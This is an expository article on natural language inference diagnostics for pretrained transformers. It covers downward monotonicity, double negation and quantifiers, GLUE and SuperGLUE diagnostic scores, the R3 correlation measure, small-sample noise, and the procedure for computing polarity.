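# Monotonicity, double negation and quantifiers in pretrained transformers: what diagnostic tests show and why models fail

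## Deciding whether one sentence follows from another

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether, if one sentence (the premise) is true, a second sentence (the hypothesis) must be true, must be false, or could be either. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to test how well programs handle meaning. Language models came to do well on most sentence pairs, but they had far more trouble when the answer depended on a logical word such as "no", "not", "all" or "some". On some tests of such pairs, they did no better than guessing, or worse.

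Four patterns of inference recur in this work. The examples here come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language-understanding tests that includes a small hand-built set for diagnosing errors.

| Pattern | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward monotone | I have no pet squirrels. | I have no happy pet squirrels. | Yes |
| Double negation | The market is not impossible to navigate. | The market is possible to navigate. | Yes |
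| Universal | All parakeets have two wings. | My parakeet has two wings. | Yes |
| Existential | Some parakeets have two wings. | My parakeet has two wings. | No |

"I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels" because the position after "no" is downward monotone, which means that a more specific term can replace a more general one there and the sentence stays true. "Not impossible" means "possible" because "not" applies directly to "impossible" and cancels the negation inside it. "All parakeets have two wings" entails "My parakeet has two wings", but "Some parakeets have two wings" does not, because the two-winged birds could all belong to other people. Real parakeets do have two wings, so the hypothesis is almost certainly true, but it still does not follow from the premise about "some parakeets".

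### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

NLI data sets label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true in an entailment pair and false in a contradiction pair. All other pairs are neutral. The order of the sentences matters, because "My parakeet has two wings" entails "Some parakeets have two wings", but the reverse pair is neutral.

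Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, compares how linguists and data set builders define entailment. In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every possible situation that makes the first true. But the guidelines for an early NLI data set told annotators to accept very probable inferences even if they were not completely certain.

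Much of the research on these patterns uses MultiNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), a corpus that also relies on ordinary judgement. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of American English, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls. They hired 387 crowd workers, who used each premise and their knowledge of the world to write three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. For the development and test portions, four more workers then labelled each pair. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the final one 88.7% of the time.

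In the existential parakeet pair, a worker who knows about parakeets could reasonably call the hypothesis definitely correct. Tests of logical words apply the strict standard, so they grade a model trained on MultiNLI by a slightly different rule from the one it learned. The looseness also affects results for very large models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MultiNLI pairs on which the largest model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had the "wrong" answer, and found that every one left some room for interpretation.

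### What a pretrained transformer is

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position.

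The vectors then pass through attention heads, the part of the network that moves information between words. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it can see, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once:

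Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns a row of numbers into weights. In "I have no happy pet squirrels", for example, a head could put most of its weight for "squirrels" on "no", and the vector for "squirrels" would then contain some information about the negation. The design doesn't guarantee that a trained head does this.

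A single head has to average the information it picks up, so the network runs several in parallel, eight in the original design of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer consists of these heads and a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. The layers are stacked, and according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), the heads in each layer take their queries, keys and values from the output of the layer before. Attention links every pair of input tokens directly, while older recurrent networks might need two or more steps to cover a sequence, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) notes. A "no" at the start of the premise is therefore one step away from the last word of the hypothesis, so distance alone is a poor explanation when a model misses it.

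Pretraining sets a network's parameters by training it to guess missing words in ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In training, 15% of the tokens were picked at random and most of those were replaced with a blank marker, and the network learned to recover the originals from the words on both sides. It also learned to tell whether one sentence really came after another. The smaller version has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and the larger has 24 layers of 16. OpenAI's GPT models instead learn to predict the next token, and each token can attend only to what is on its left. Most large models now used as chatbots also work from left to right.

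### Three ways of testing a model

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, those examples usually come from MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Devlin and colleagues joined the premise and hypothesis into a single input, put a special token in front, and fed that token's final vector into a new output layer with a row of weights for each label. For the smaller BERT model, this layer adds 2,304 weights to about 110 million parameters, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. On test pairs from the genres in their training data, the smaller model reached 84.6% accuracy and the larger one 86.7%. Always giving the most common label scores 36.5%, and the best of the three models that Williams and colleagues had tried reached 72.3%.

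Blank-filling tests a pretrained model without changing it. The tester gives the model a sentence with a gap, or an unfinished sentence, and records the probability of each possible word. To test negation, one might compare the model's top-ranked words after "A parakeet is a" and "A parakeet is not a". If "bird" ranks first in both cases, "not" has too little effect on the model's predictions.

In prompting, the tester gives the model a premise and a hypothesis and asks in words whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The prompt may contain a few solved examples or none, and the tester may ask for an immediate answer or let the model write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning gives the model more computation to use on the problem and a chance to correct a bad first guess, because each step becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

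Scores from these formats do not measure the same thing, so ranking them together is misleading. For example, random guessing gets a third of the items right with three equally common labels, half with two candidate words, and almost none with an open blank, since BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

The formats also differ in what a failure can mean. A fine-tuned model combines what it learned in pretraining and from MultiNLI, which contains very few pairs like those in logical tests. Only 0.9% of MultiNLI's hypotheses come from deleting words from the premise, and 1.2% come from adding, replacing or moving a single word. A fine-tuned model that fails on "no pet squirrels" may not have learned what "no" does, or it may have learned from MultiNLI that two nearly identical sentences usually agree. If it succeeds, it may have learned something from the labelled pairs that it didn't learn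 in pretraining.

Blank-filling avoids the labelled data, but it measures which words are likely, and these may not be the words that follow logically. People seldom write falsehoods or platitudes, and training a model to imitate text does not specifically reward truthful completions.

Prompting tests whether a model can report a judgement as well as whether it can make one. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting with direct measurement of word and sentence probabilities in six models, three of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across four experiments on word prediction, plausibility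 and grammar, comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the less a prompt resembled that comparison, the more weakly its results correlated with it. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They did not test inference, and their prompts contained no solved examples, so applying the result to NLI is an extrapolation.

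Madaan and colleagues gave six Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions from five natural language inference benchmarks and took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. With no solved examples in the prompt, all six did poorly on every benchmark but one. Adding one example raised accuracy markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The models' parameters were the same throughout, so a low score without examples reflects the prompt as much as the model. These were base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so a chatbot may need the examples less.

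Results in different formats also tend to come from separate groups working on separate models. According to Madaan and colleagues in 2024, among the papers introducing major large language models, only GPT-3's reported an NLI score, and that score covered one part of one benchmark.

### Why small logical words make a good test

Changing a single word can change the answer while nearly everything else on the page stays the same. The clearest demonstrations are in FraCaS, a set of inference problems that Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, wrote for a European research project on computational semantics. Four of its problems concern commissioners who either "spend time at home" or "spend a lot of time at home":

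| The sentence begins | From "a lot of time" to "time" | From "time" to "a lot of time" |
|---|---|---|
| At least three commissioners | Yes | Don't know |
| At most ten commissioners | Don't know | Yes |

A program that ignores the opening phrase will get at most half of these right. The GLUE items that AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) reproduce in their survey of diagnostic sets cover all three labels by changing only the quantifier in one sentence. "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" entails the same sentence with "someone" and contradicts the one with "no one", while going from "someone" to "everyone" is neutral. The shared words are the same in all three pairs, so a program that judged by overlap would have to give them all the same label. Earlier systems had this weakness, and MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, described most approaches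 of their day as "easily confounded" by inferences involving monotonicity.

The vocabulary also helps. "No" and "some" are among the most common words in English, so lack of exposure to them cannot explain a model's failure, and the answers require no knowledge of commissioners or squirrels.

Passing such a test shows less about a system than failing it does. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that some of their problems were very elementary, and that solving them in isolation should perhaps not count for much, since finding the relevant premises in a long text is harder. They also insisted that a fair test must include inferences that do not hold, because otherwise a program could pass by always agreeing. Always agreeing still does fairly well on FraCaS, where 180 of the 346 problems have the plain answer "yes", 94 have "don't know" and 31 have "no". The other 41 mostly have longer or qualified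 answers, such as "Yes, on one reading".

### From FraCaS to later diagnostic sets

FraCaS was meant for programs that parsed a sentence, built a logical representation of it and reasoned over that representation. But scoring requires only the program's answer, so this 1996 test also works on neural networks. Haruta (2022) calls this black-box evaluation. The FraCaS project did not evaluate any system on the suite. MacCartney later put the problems into machine-readable form, as *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, and turned the questions into statements, so that "yes", "no" and "don't know" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The field had by then moved from test suites, which people design to cover particular phenomena, to test corpora, which Poliak describes as reflecting the mix of sentences in real text. Corpora on the scale of MultiNLI made it possible to train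 neural networks on the task, but a single accuracy figure over thousands of mixed pairs barely changes when a model fails on "no". So in 2018 Wang and colleagues went back to hand-built items, with categories based roughly on those of FraCaS and sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers. Chinese and Arabic sets followed, both with labels for double negation and monotonicity. FraCaS is still in use. The French benchmark *COLE* (2025) includes a version of it, along with a machine-translated set of problems on quantifiers.

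## How near-chance scores are measured and what they mean

Much of the early evidence that language models guess on words such as "no" comes from the diagnostic set that Wang and colleagues published with GLUE in 2018. It has about 1,100 examples, but on average only about 30 test each logical pattern. A model that scores near zero on 30 examples may be guessing, applying a rule in the wrong direction, giving nearly everything the same label, or having bad luck with a small sample, and the score alone is often not enough to tell which.

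### Building the examples

Wang and colleagues worked from a list of 33 phenomena, twelve of them under the heading of logic. For each one, they looked for a real sentence that would show it after a little editing, and made a pair of sentences that differ as little as possible. They labelled each pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. One pair consists of a news sentence about a meeting whose timing "has not been set" and a version with "considered" in place of "set". If nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it, so the "considered" sentence entails the "set" sentence. The reverse is neutral, because people can consider a date without settling on it.

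In the whole set, 42% of the examples are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. A program that always answers "entailment" therefore gets 42% right, which is better than guessing evenly among three labels.

Labelling both directions makes some bad strategies easy to spot. In the squirrel pair, having no pet squirrels entails having no happy pet squirrels, but the reverse is neutral. A program that assumes a sentence stays true when it loses a word gets both directions wrong, because it rejects the first inference and accepts the second. The same assumption works for "I have a happy pet squirrel", so a model could easily pick it up from ordinary sentences.

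An example can have several tags, so the four broad categories add up to 1,440 examples instead of 1,100. A tag can also cover quite different inferences. "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" is tagged as double negation, but its two negations don't cancel. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails it, because someone who has seen no hummingbirds has seen no perched ones. This is the same kind of inference as in the squirrel example, with "hummingbird not flying" as the more specific term. A model that had learned to turn "not impossible" into "possible" could still fail here, and a single score for double negation averages over both kinds of example.

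### Checking for giveaways and disputed labels

In crowdsourced NLI data, the label can often be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis alone. To check the diagnostic set for this flaw, Wang and colleagues trained two simple word-based classifiers on hypotheses without their premises, one from MultiNLI and the other from SNLI, an older NLI corpus with 550,000 pairs. On the diagnostic examples, the MultiNLI classifier got 36.4% right and the SNLI classifier 32.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

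That is good evidence that the giveaways in those two corpora don't carry over to the diagnostic examples. But it can't rule out cues that depend on both sentences together, or cues peculiar to the diagnostic set, and the universal quantifier examples turned out to have some.

To provide a human baseline, six researchers in language processing each labelled the same 50 sentence pairs (100 examples). Their agreement was 0.73 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They averaged 0.80 against the official labels on R3, the measure also used for the models. So the specialists disagreed with those labels fairly often, and a model that scored 0.80 would match their average.

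The human score of 0.80 applies to the set as a whole. A random 100 of the 1,100 examples would include only about three from a category of 30, too few to give a usable human score for downward monotone or double negation. Later crowd and laboratory studies measured how people handle these categories.

Some of the disagreement is about whether two phrases refer to the same thing. AL Jallad and colleagues give the example of "the dog is brown" and "the animal is white". The sentences contradict each other if the dog and the animal are the same creature, and are neutral if they are not. GLUE's rule is to assume one creature when the descriptions match closely enough, but its creators admitted that users might not accept every resulting label. They suggested merging neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment".

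### The R3 score

Accuracy is a poor measure for a set like this because the labels are not equally common. Wang and colleagues used a correlation called R3 instead, which Jan Gorodkin had published in a computational biology journal in 2004. It extends the Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard score for two-way classification, to three labels:

R = (c·s − Σ p_k t_k) / √((s² − Σ p_k²)(s² − Σ t_k²))

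Here s is the number of examples and c is the number the model gets right. For each label k, t_k is the number of examples whose correct label is k, and p_k is the number of times the model answered k. The sums run over the three labels.

The numerator compares the number of examples the model gets right with the number it would get right on average, Σ p_k t_k / s, if its answers were randomly shuffled among the examples. R is positive when the model beats that average and negative when it falls short. The denominator scales the result so that a perfect score is 1. If a model always gives the same label, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and R is set to 0 by convention. Published tables usually multiply R by 100.

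Suppose a category has 15 entailment and 15 neutral examples, and a model gets 5 of each right. Its accuracy is 10 out of 30, or 33%, which looks like three-way guessing. If all its mistakes confuse these two labels with each other, it has used each label 15 times. The first term of the numerator is then 10 × 30 = 300, and the sum is 15 × 15 + 15 × 15 = 450. Each bracket in the denominator is 900 − 450 = 450, so R = −150 / 450 = −0.33.

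The mistakes could have gone elsewhere, and then the same accuracy gives a different R:

| Answers on the 20 examples it gets wrong | Times it answers entailment / neutral / contradiction | Accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other of the two correct labels | 15 / 15 / 0 | 33% | −0.33 |
| Half the other label, half contradiction | 10 / 10 / 10 | 33% | 0 |
| Always contradiction | 5 / 5 / 20 | 33% | +0.33 |

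The positive score of the model in the bottom row is justified. It predicts "entailment" only five times and "neutral" only five times, but all ten of these predictions are correct. The predictions of the model in the top row carry information about the correct labels, but in reverse. Only a third of its "entailment" predictions are correct, and swapping its two labels would raise its accuracy from 33% to 67%.

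The lowest possible score also depends on the labels. A model that swaps two equally common labels every time scores −1. With three equally common labels, a model that gets every example wrong scores between −0.5 and −0.61. A score of −0.3 can therefore be a mild failure in one category and a fairly severe one in another.

### How much thirty examples can show

The diagnostic set has 364 examples with a logic tag, which would be about 30 for each of the twelve logical phenomena if they were spread evenly. If a model's true accuracy on such examples is 50%, its score on a sample of 30 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 0.091. The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors on either side, about ±18 points, so the model could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. The margin shrinks to ±5 points for all 364 logic examples and ±3 for the full set of 1,100.

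Correlations are just as unstable. For pure guessing on 30 examples with equally common labels, R falls within about 0.36 of zero 95% of the time if there are two labels, and within about 0.25 if there are three. These figures are a rough guide because they treat the examples as independent, although most come in mirrored pairs and some share a source sentence.

### The 2018 scores by category

None of the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested in the GLUE paper was a transformer. Most were BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. Some added ELMo or CoVe, two earlier kinds of pretrained word vector, or a simple form of attention between the two sentences. The rest were older programs that turn each sentence into a single vector, such as InferSent, GenSen and plain averaging of word vectors. Here are six of them, with R3 multiplied by 100:

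| System | Whole set | Universal | Double negation | Downward monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 9 | 3 | 13 | −11 |
| BiLSTM | 21 | 70 | 4 | 12 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 20 | 70 | 42 | −3 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | 28 | 85 | 42 | −3 |
| InferSent | 18 | 77 | −20 | −9 |
| GenSen | 20 | 78 | 2 | 12 |

Across the 17 systems, scores ranged from −20 to 42 on double negation and from −11 to 12 on downward monotone. Scores on universal quantification ranged from 50 to 85, except for averaged word vectors, which scored 3.

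The GLUE team found that spotting a word like "all" was often enough to answer the universal examples, so the scores don't show that these systems understood "all" but not "no". AL Jallad and colleagues reproduce five of the "principles to live by" items, and the three contradictions among them all contain "no one" or "doesn't". A rule that answers "contradiction" if either sentence has a negative word, and "entailment" otherwise, gets four of the five right and scores R = 0.69, although it ignores the difference between "everyone" and "someone". Five examples prove nothing about the whole category, but if the rule did as well there, it would match most of the baselines, which scored around 70.

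Wang and colleagues warned against comparing scores between categories, because they chose the examples by hand to illustrate phenomena and did not try to match the categories for difficulty. They recommended comparing different models on the same category, or using the scores to decide which errors to read. By that standard, the BiLSTM's scores of 70 for universals and 12 for downward monotone shouldn't be compared with each other.

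Even comparisons within a category are unreliable with so few examples. All the downward monotone scores fall within the range that guessing on 30 examples would produce. The 17 systems have only six different scores in that column, with four at 12, five at 8 and four at −3, as one would expect if a handful of examples decide the result. In double negation, the GLUE team credited ELMo with a real improvement, and 42 is more than guessing would usually give. But the same two designs scored 2 and 5 when trained on all the GLUE tasks at once instead of one at a time, so it is hard to say how much of the 42 came from ELMo.

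The models' individual predictions gave better evidence about downward monotonicity than their near-zero scores, which could not have revealed the systematic error in them. The models with attention had learned that deleting a word, or replacing it with a more general one, is a sign of entailment. They applied this rule in the wrong direction, treating "no pet squirrels" like "a pet squirrel". They can't have done this on every mirrored pair, because they would then have scored near −100.

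### Transformers on the same examples

Transformers soon raised scores on GLUE's main tasks. By July 2019 the best overall score was 88.4, above an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. On the diagnostic set, the score was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for experts. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder set of tasks to replace GLUE, reported these figures and noted that models were still near or below chance on some phenomena.

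Scores on double negation had improved since the first baselines, but scores on downward monotonicity had not. They called downward monotonicity and disjunction (sentences with "or") "adversarial", presumably meaning that patterns which help models elsewhere lead them to the wrong answer here. They published the category scores of the GLUE submissions as a chart without a table of numbers, so the direction of change is clearer than its size.

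SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic examples but changed the scoring. It merged neutral and contradiction, as the GLUE team had suggested, and used the two-way Matthews coefficient. It also required systems to answer with the classifier they had trained for another task, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), which has only 2,500 training pairs. The larger version of BERT scored 23. BERT++, the same pretrained network fine-tuned on MultiNLI and then on RTE, scored 38. Always giving the most common label scored 0, and people scored 77.

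The 15 points between BERT and BERT++ came entirely from labelled examples, since pretraining was identical. A fine-tuned model's low diagnostic score therefore partly reflects its fine-tuning data. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that pretraining without "the right kind of supervision" leaves out many details that matter for meaning. BERT++'s gain fits that view, although even after training on MultiNLI the model scored 39 points below people.

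SuperGLUE's human score of 77 and the experts' 0.80 come from different procedures. SuperGLUE used crowd workers, who first practised on up to 30 RTE examples. Five of them labelled each of 100 diagnostic examples, and the majority answer was right 88% of the time. A majority vote removes many individual errors, whereas the experts' score was an average over individuals who chose among three labels.

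Merging the labels also changes what a score measures. In the example with 15 entailment and 15 neutral items, the model that answered "contradiction" on every miss had an accuracy of 33% and an R of 0.33. Under SuperGLUE's rules, its ten wrong answers on neutral items become correct, so its accuracy rises to 67% and its R to 0.45. The model that swapped entailment and neutral stays at 33% and −0.33. The merged scoring no longer penalises confusion between neutral and contradiction, but it still penalises inferences made in the wrong direction, the error that matters most for monotonicity.

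Larger models then closed much of the remaining gap. In the talk slides *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman (2019) reported that T5, a much larger transformer from Google, scored ten points below people on the SuperGLUE diagnostic. If that gap is on the same scale as the other scores, T5 scored in the high sixties. Bowman gave no breakdown by category, but illustrated the remaining difficulty with examples of prepositional phrases: "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends".

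After that, published category scores are hard to find. The GLUE website computed them for every submission, but papers announcing new systems had little reason to print them. *SMART* (2019), which describes a fine-tuning method, gives one overall diagnostic score for each rival it lists from the GLUE leaderboard. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), which describes the model Vega v2, shows that by October 2022 the top average score on the SuperGLUE leaderboard was 91.3, above the human score of 89.8. But that average leaves out the diagnostic set, and so does the paper's main results table. A system could therefore lead the leaderboard without handling "no" or "not impossible" any better, and readers of the paper announcing it would not know.

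### Four causes of a low score

The term "near chance" suggests a model that lacks the knowledge being tested and is guessing. Such a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, and R stays around zero however many examples the testers add. Its accuracy depends on how many labels it guesses among, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the label counts.

A model that usually applies a rule backwards scores reliably below zero. BERT later scored −67.5 on the downward examples, far outside the range expected from guessing on 30 examples. Such a model is in one sense better than one that can't tell the two kinds of example apart, because it distinguishes them but swaps their labels. A model that applies the rule backwards only about half the time can score close to zero. If it applies the downward rule correctly to seven of 15 mirrored pairs and backwards to the other eight,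 it gets 14 of 30 examples right and scores −6.7 on the same scale, which looks like guessing even though the model followed a rule on every pair. Detecting this requires sorting the mistakes by direction, as the GLUE team did.

A model that favours one label will also get an R of about zero, and counting its answers will usually reveal the bias. If it answered "entailment" for 28 of 30 examples, the score is little evidence of whether it can tell them apart. It may well give entailment a higher probability where that is correct, but still a high enough probability on the other examples to give the same answer.

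The choice of measure can change how much a model appears to know, as tests on a related question show. English allows "any" in "I see kids who are not eating any cookies" but not in "I see any kids who are not eating cookies". In the 2019 talk, Bowman described several ways of testing whether BERT knows the difference. When BERT had to label each sentence as acceptable or not, it seemed to know a little. When the testers checked only whether the trained model gave the better sentence of a pair a higher probability of being acceptable, its knowledge looked complete. These two tests could use the same training and differ only in the measure. When the testers used BERT's own word predictions, without any training on the task, it did better than chance but not especially well.

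For logical words, the equivalent of the second measure is sensitivity to negation, which is whether adding a negation moves the model's preference in the right direction, even if its final answer stays wrong. A model can have this sensitivity and still score zero on the diagnostic set. The zero matters because anyone who relies on the model's answers gets wrong answers, but the fault is different from that of a model that ignores negation.

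Noise can produce any of these patterns in a group of 30 examples, including a score that looks like a reversed rule. Testing another model on the same 30 does not remove the noise, because the quirks of those examples affect every model. Errors in the answer key make this worse, since one wrong label in 30 moves accuracy by more than three points. The remedy is more examples, with labels that people agree on. Bowman's 2020 version of the talk proposed test sets of at least 100,000 examples on which people score above 99%. At 50% accuracy, a set of that size has a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, compared with ±18 for a typical logical category in GLUE. Bowman thought such sets could be built, but called the work slow, expensive and risky.

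## Upward and downward monotonicity

A tester needs to know which direction of inference is valid to judge whether a model has drawn it backwards. For most sentences with "no", "every" or "if", a short procedure can determine this. The procedure uses the mathematical distinction between functions that preserve order and functions that reverse it.

### Keeping, reversing or losing the order

The idea is easier to see with numbers. Doubling 3 and 4 keeps them in order (6 is less than 8), and changing their signs reverses them (−4 is less than −3). Taking the absolute value, which drops any minus sign, does neither consistently, since it keeps 3 and 4 in order but reverses −4 and −3.

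Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define two kinds of function between ordered sets. A function f is monotonic if a ≤ b always implies f(a) ≤ f(b), and antitonic if a ≤ b always implies f(b) ≤ f(a). Van Eijck, in *Natural Logic for Natural Language*, calls these functions order-preserving and order-reversing.

To apply this to language, read ≤ between two terms as "is at least as specific as", so that textbook ≤ book, and read ≤ between two sentences as "entails". A sentence with a gap, such as "Some boxes contain ___", is then a function that takes a term and returns a sentence. The gap is upward monotone if the function preserves order, downward monotone if it reverses order, and non-monotone if it does neither. Bylinina and Tikhonov (2021), in *Transformers in the loop*, illustrate all three with boxes:

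| The sentence begins | From "contain textbooks" to "contain books" | From "contain books" to "contain textbooks" | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some boxes | Follows | Does not follow | Upward |
| No boxes | Does not follow | Follows | Downward |
| Exactly five boxes | Does not follow | Does not follow | Non-monotone |

If exactly five boxes contain textbooks and a sixth contains a novel, then at least six boxes contain books. If exactly five boxes contain books but one of them holds only novels, then at most four contain textbooks. So replacing "textbooks" with "books" in a sentence with "exactly five", or the reverse, can make a true sentence false.

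"Exactly five" means "at least five and at most five", which joins an upward quantifier to a downward one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*, "an even number of" cannot be split up like this. Barwise and Cooper proposed in 1981 that every simple determiner (a word like "every" or "no") is either monotone or a conjunction of monotone quantifiers, so no language would have a simple word that means "an even number of". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, try to explain this pattern by how easy the meanings are to learn.

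### Directions of the common quantifiers

A quantifier takes two arguments, and each has its own direction. In "Every dog barks", the restrictor is "dog" and the scope is "barks". Icard and Moss give these directions:

| Quantifier | Restrictor | Scope | An inference that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | Downward | Upward | Every dog barks → Every poodle barks |
| some | Upward | Upward | Some poodles bark → Some dogs bark |
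| no | Downward | Downward | No dogs bark → No poodles bark |
| not every | Upward | Downward | Not every poodle barks → Not every dog barks |
| most | Non-monotone | Upward | Most dogs bark loudly → Most dogs bark |
| exactly n | Non-monotone | Non-monotone | None in general |

These entries follow from what the quantifiers mean. "Every dog barks" means that all the dogs are among the barkers, so it stays true if we replace the dogs with a smaller group of dogs or the barkers with a wider group. "Most dogs bark" requires more barking dogs than silent ones. Suppose there are ten dogs, and four are poodles. If all the dogs except the poodles bark, most dogs bark but most poodles don't. If only the poodles bark, most poodles bark but most dogs don't.

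"At least n" is monotone in the same directions as "some", and "at most n" in the same directions as "no". This explains the answers to the FraCaS problems about commissioners, where "a lot of time" is more specific than "time".

Words like "any" and "ever" generally need a downward position, which gives a rough check on the table. "Every student who read any of the books passed", with "any" in the restrictor, is grammatical, but "Every student read any of the books", with "any" in the scope, is not. Bylinina and Tikhonov note that the evidence on non-monotone positions conflicts.

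Some operators have no agreed classification. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, points to "only" and "many". "Only Ann eats fruit" seems to imply "Only Ann eats apples", but the inference fails if Ann eats nothing but pears. It holds only if we assume that Ann eats apples, so semanticists disagree about whether "only" is downward monotone. "Many" can mean a large number or a large share. If a large number of poodles bark, then a large number of dogs bark, but a large share of poodles may be a tiny share of dogs.

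Choi labelled 200 sentences from NLI data by hand and compared the labels with the output of a program that looks for trigger words. The two sets of labels differed on 25 sentences, about ten of which involved operators whose direction is in dispute. Choi marked "only" as downward four times and left it as upward three times. Errors on test items with "only" or "many" are therefore weaker evidence against a model than errors on items with "no".

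### Finding the direction of a position

Sentences often contain several operators, and their effects combine. Icard and Moss distinguish monotonicity, a property of the function that an operator stands for, from polarity, which belongs to one position in one sentence. Johan van Benthem proposed a way to compute polarity in 1986, and Sánchez-Valencia worked it out in 1991. In plain words:

1. Find the operators, such as quantifiers, negations, "without" and "if".
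2. Find the arguments of each one, and look up their directions.
3. Choose the position to change, and count the order-reversing arguments that contain it.
4. Start from upward and flip once for each. An even count gives upward and an odd count gives downward. If any argument that contains the position is non-monotone, the position has no direction.
5. Compare the new term with the old one. The inference holds if the position is upward and the new term is more general, or if the position is downward and the new term is more specific.

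Step 4 is the same as multiplying signs, with +1 for preserving, −1 for reversing and 0 for non-monotone.

In "I have no pet squirrels", the phrase "pet squirrels" is in a downward position because it is the restrictor of "no", the sentence's only order-reversing operator. Replacing it with the more specific "happy pet squirrels" gives a valid inference, but replacing it with the more general "pets" does not.

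"Not every dog barks" has two operators. "Not" reverses the direction of everything after it, and "every" reverses only its restrictor. "Dog" is inside both reversals, so its position is upward, and "Not every poodle barks" entails "Not every dog barks". "Barks" is inside one, so its position is downward, and "Not every dog barks" entails "Not every dog barks loudly". Flipping both entries of the "every" row of the table therefore gives the "not every" row. Flipping the "some" row gives the "no" row, since "no dogs bark" means that it is not the case that some dogs bark.

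*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), a training set of 36,000 pairs on monotonicity, gives this example of negation inside an "if" clause: "If there are no boys dancing happily, the party might be canceled". "If" reverses the direction of inference in the clause that states the condition and preserves it in the clause that states the result. "No" reverses it again, so "boys" and "dancing happily" are in upward positions and can be replaced by more general terms. This gives "If there is no one dancing, the party might be canceled". The inference holds because when no one is dancing, no boys are dancing happily, so the original sentence applies.

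This treats "if" as a strict logical condition, but everyday conditionals don't always work that way. "If I drop this glass, it will break" hardly entails "If I drop this glass onto a pillow, it will break", although the second condition is more specific. Wang and colleagues give another kind of exception in the GLUE appendix. "If you think about it, it's the perfect reverse psychology tactic" entails that it is the perfect tactic, whether or not anyone thinks about it. Two reversals are therefore less certain when they include an "if" than when they come from "not" and "every".

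A single sentence can have positions of both kinds. Van Eijck works through "Every man that didn't laugh smiled":

| Position | Reversed by | Direction | A sentence that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | every | Downward | Every old man that didn't laugh smiled |
| laugh | every, didn't | Upward | Every man that didn't make a sound smiled |
| smiled | nothing | Upward | Every man that didn't laugh smiled or cried |

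A program that reversed every inference whenever it found a negative word would get "man" right and the other two wrong. Counting the negative words in the whole sentence would also fail, because the direction of inference at a position depends on which operators act on it.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

Van Eijck calls a marking method sound if every direction it assigns is correct, and complete if it finds every direction there is. Treating non-monotone operators as zero is sound but can miss directions. For example, "Exactly zero dogs bark" means the same as "No dogs bark", so "dogs" and "bark" are both in downward positions, but the table's entry for "exactly n" gives them no direction.

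The arithmetic in step 4 is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 5. Step 2 requires a correct grammatical analysis. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (2021), which describes a program for marking polarity, reports that an earlier program's errors in grammatical analysis often led to wrong polarity marks.

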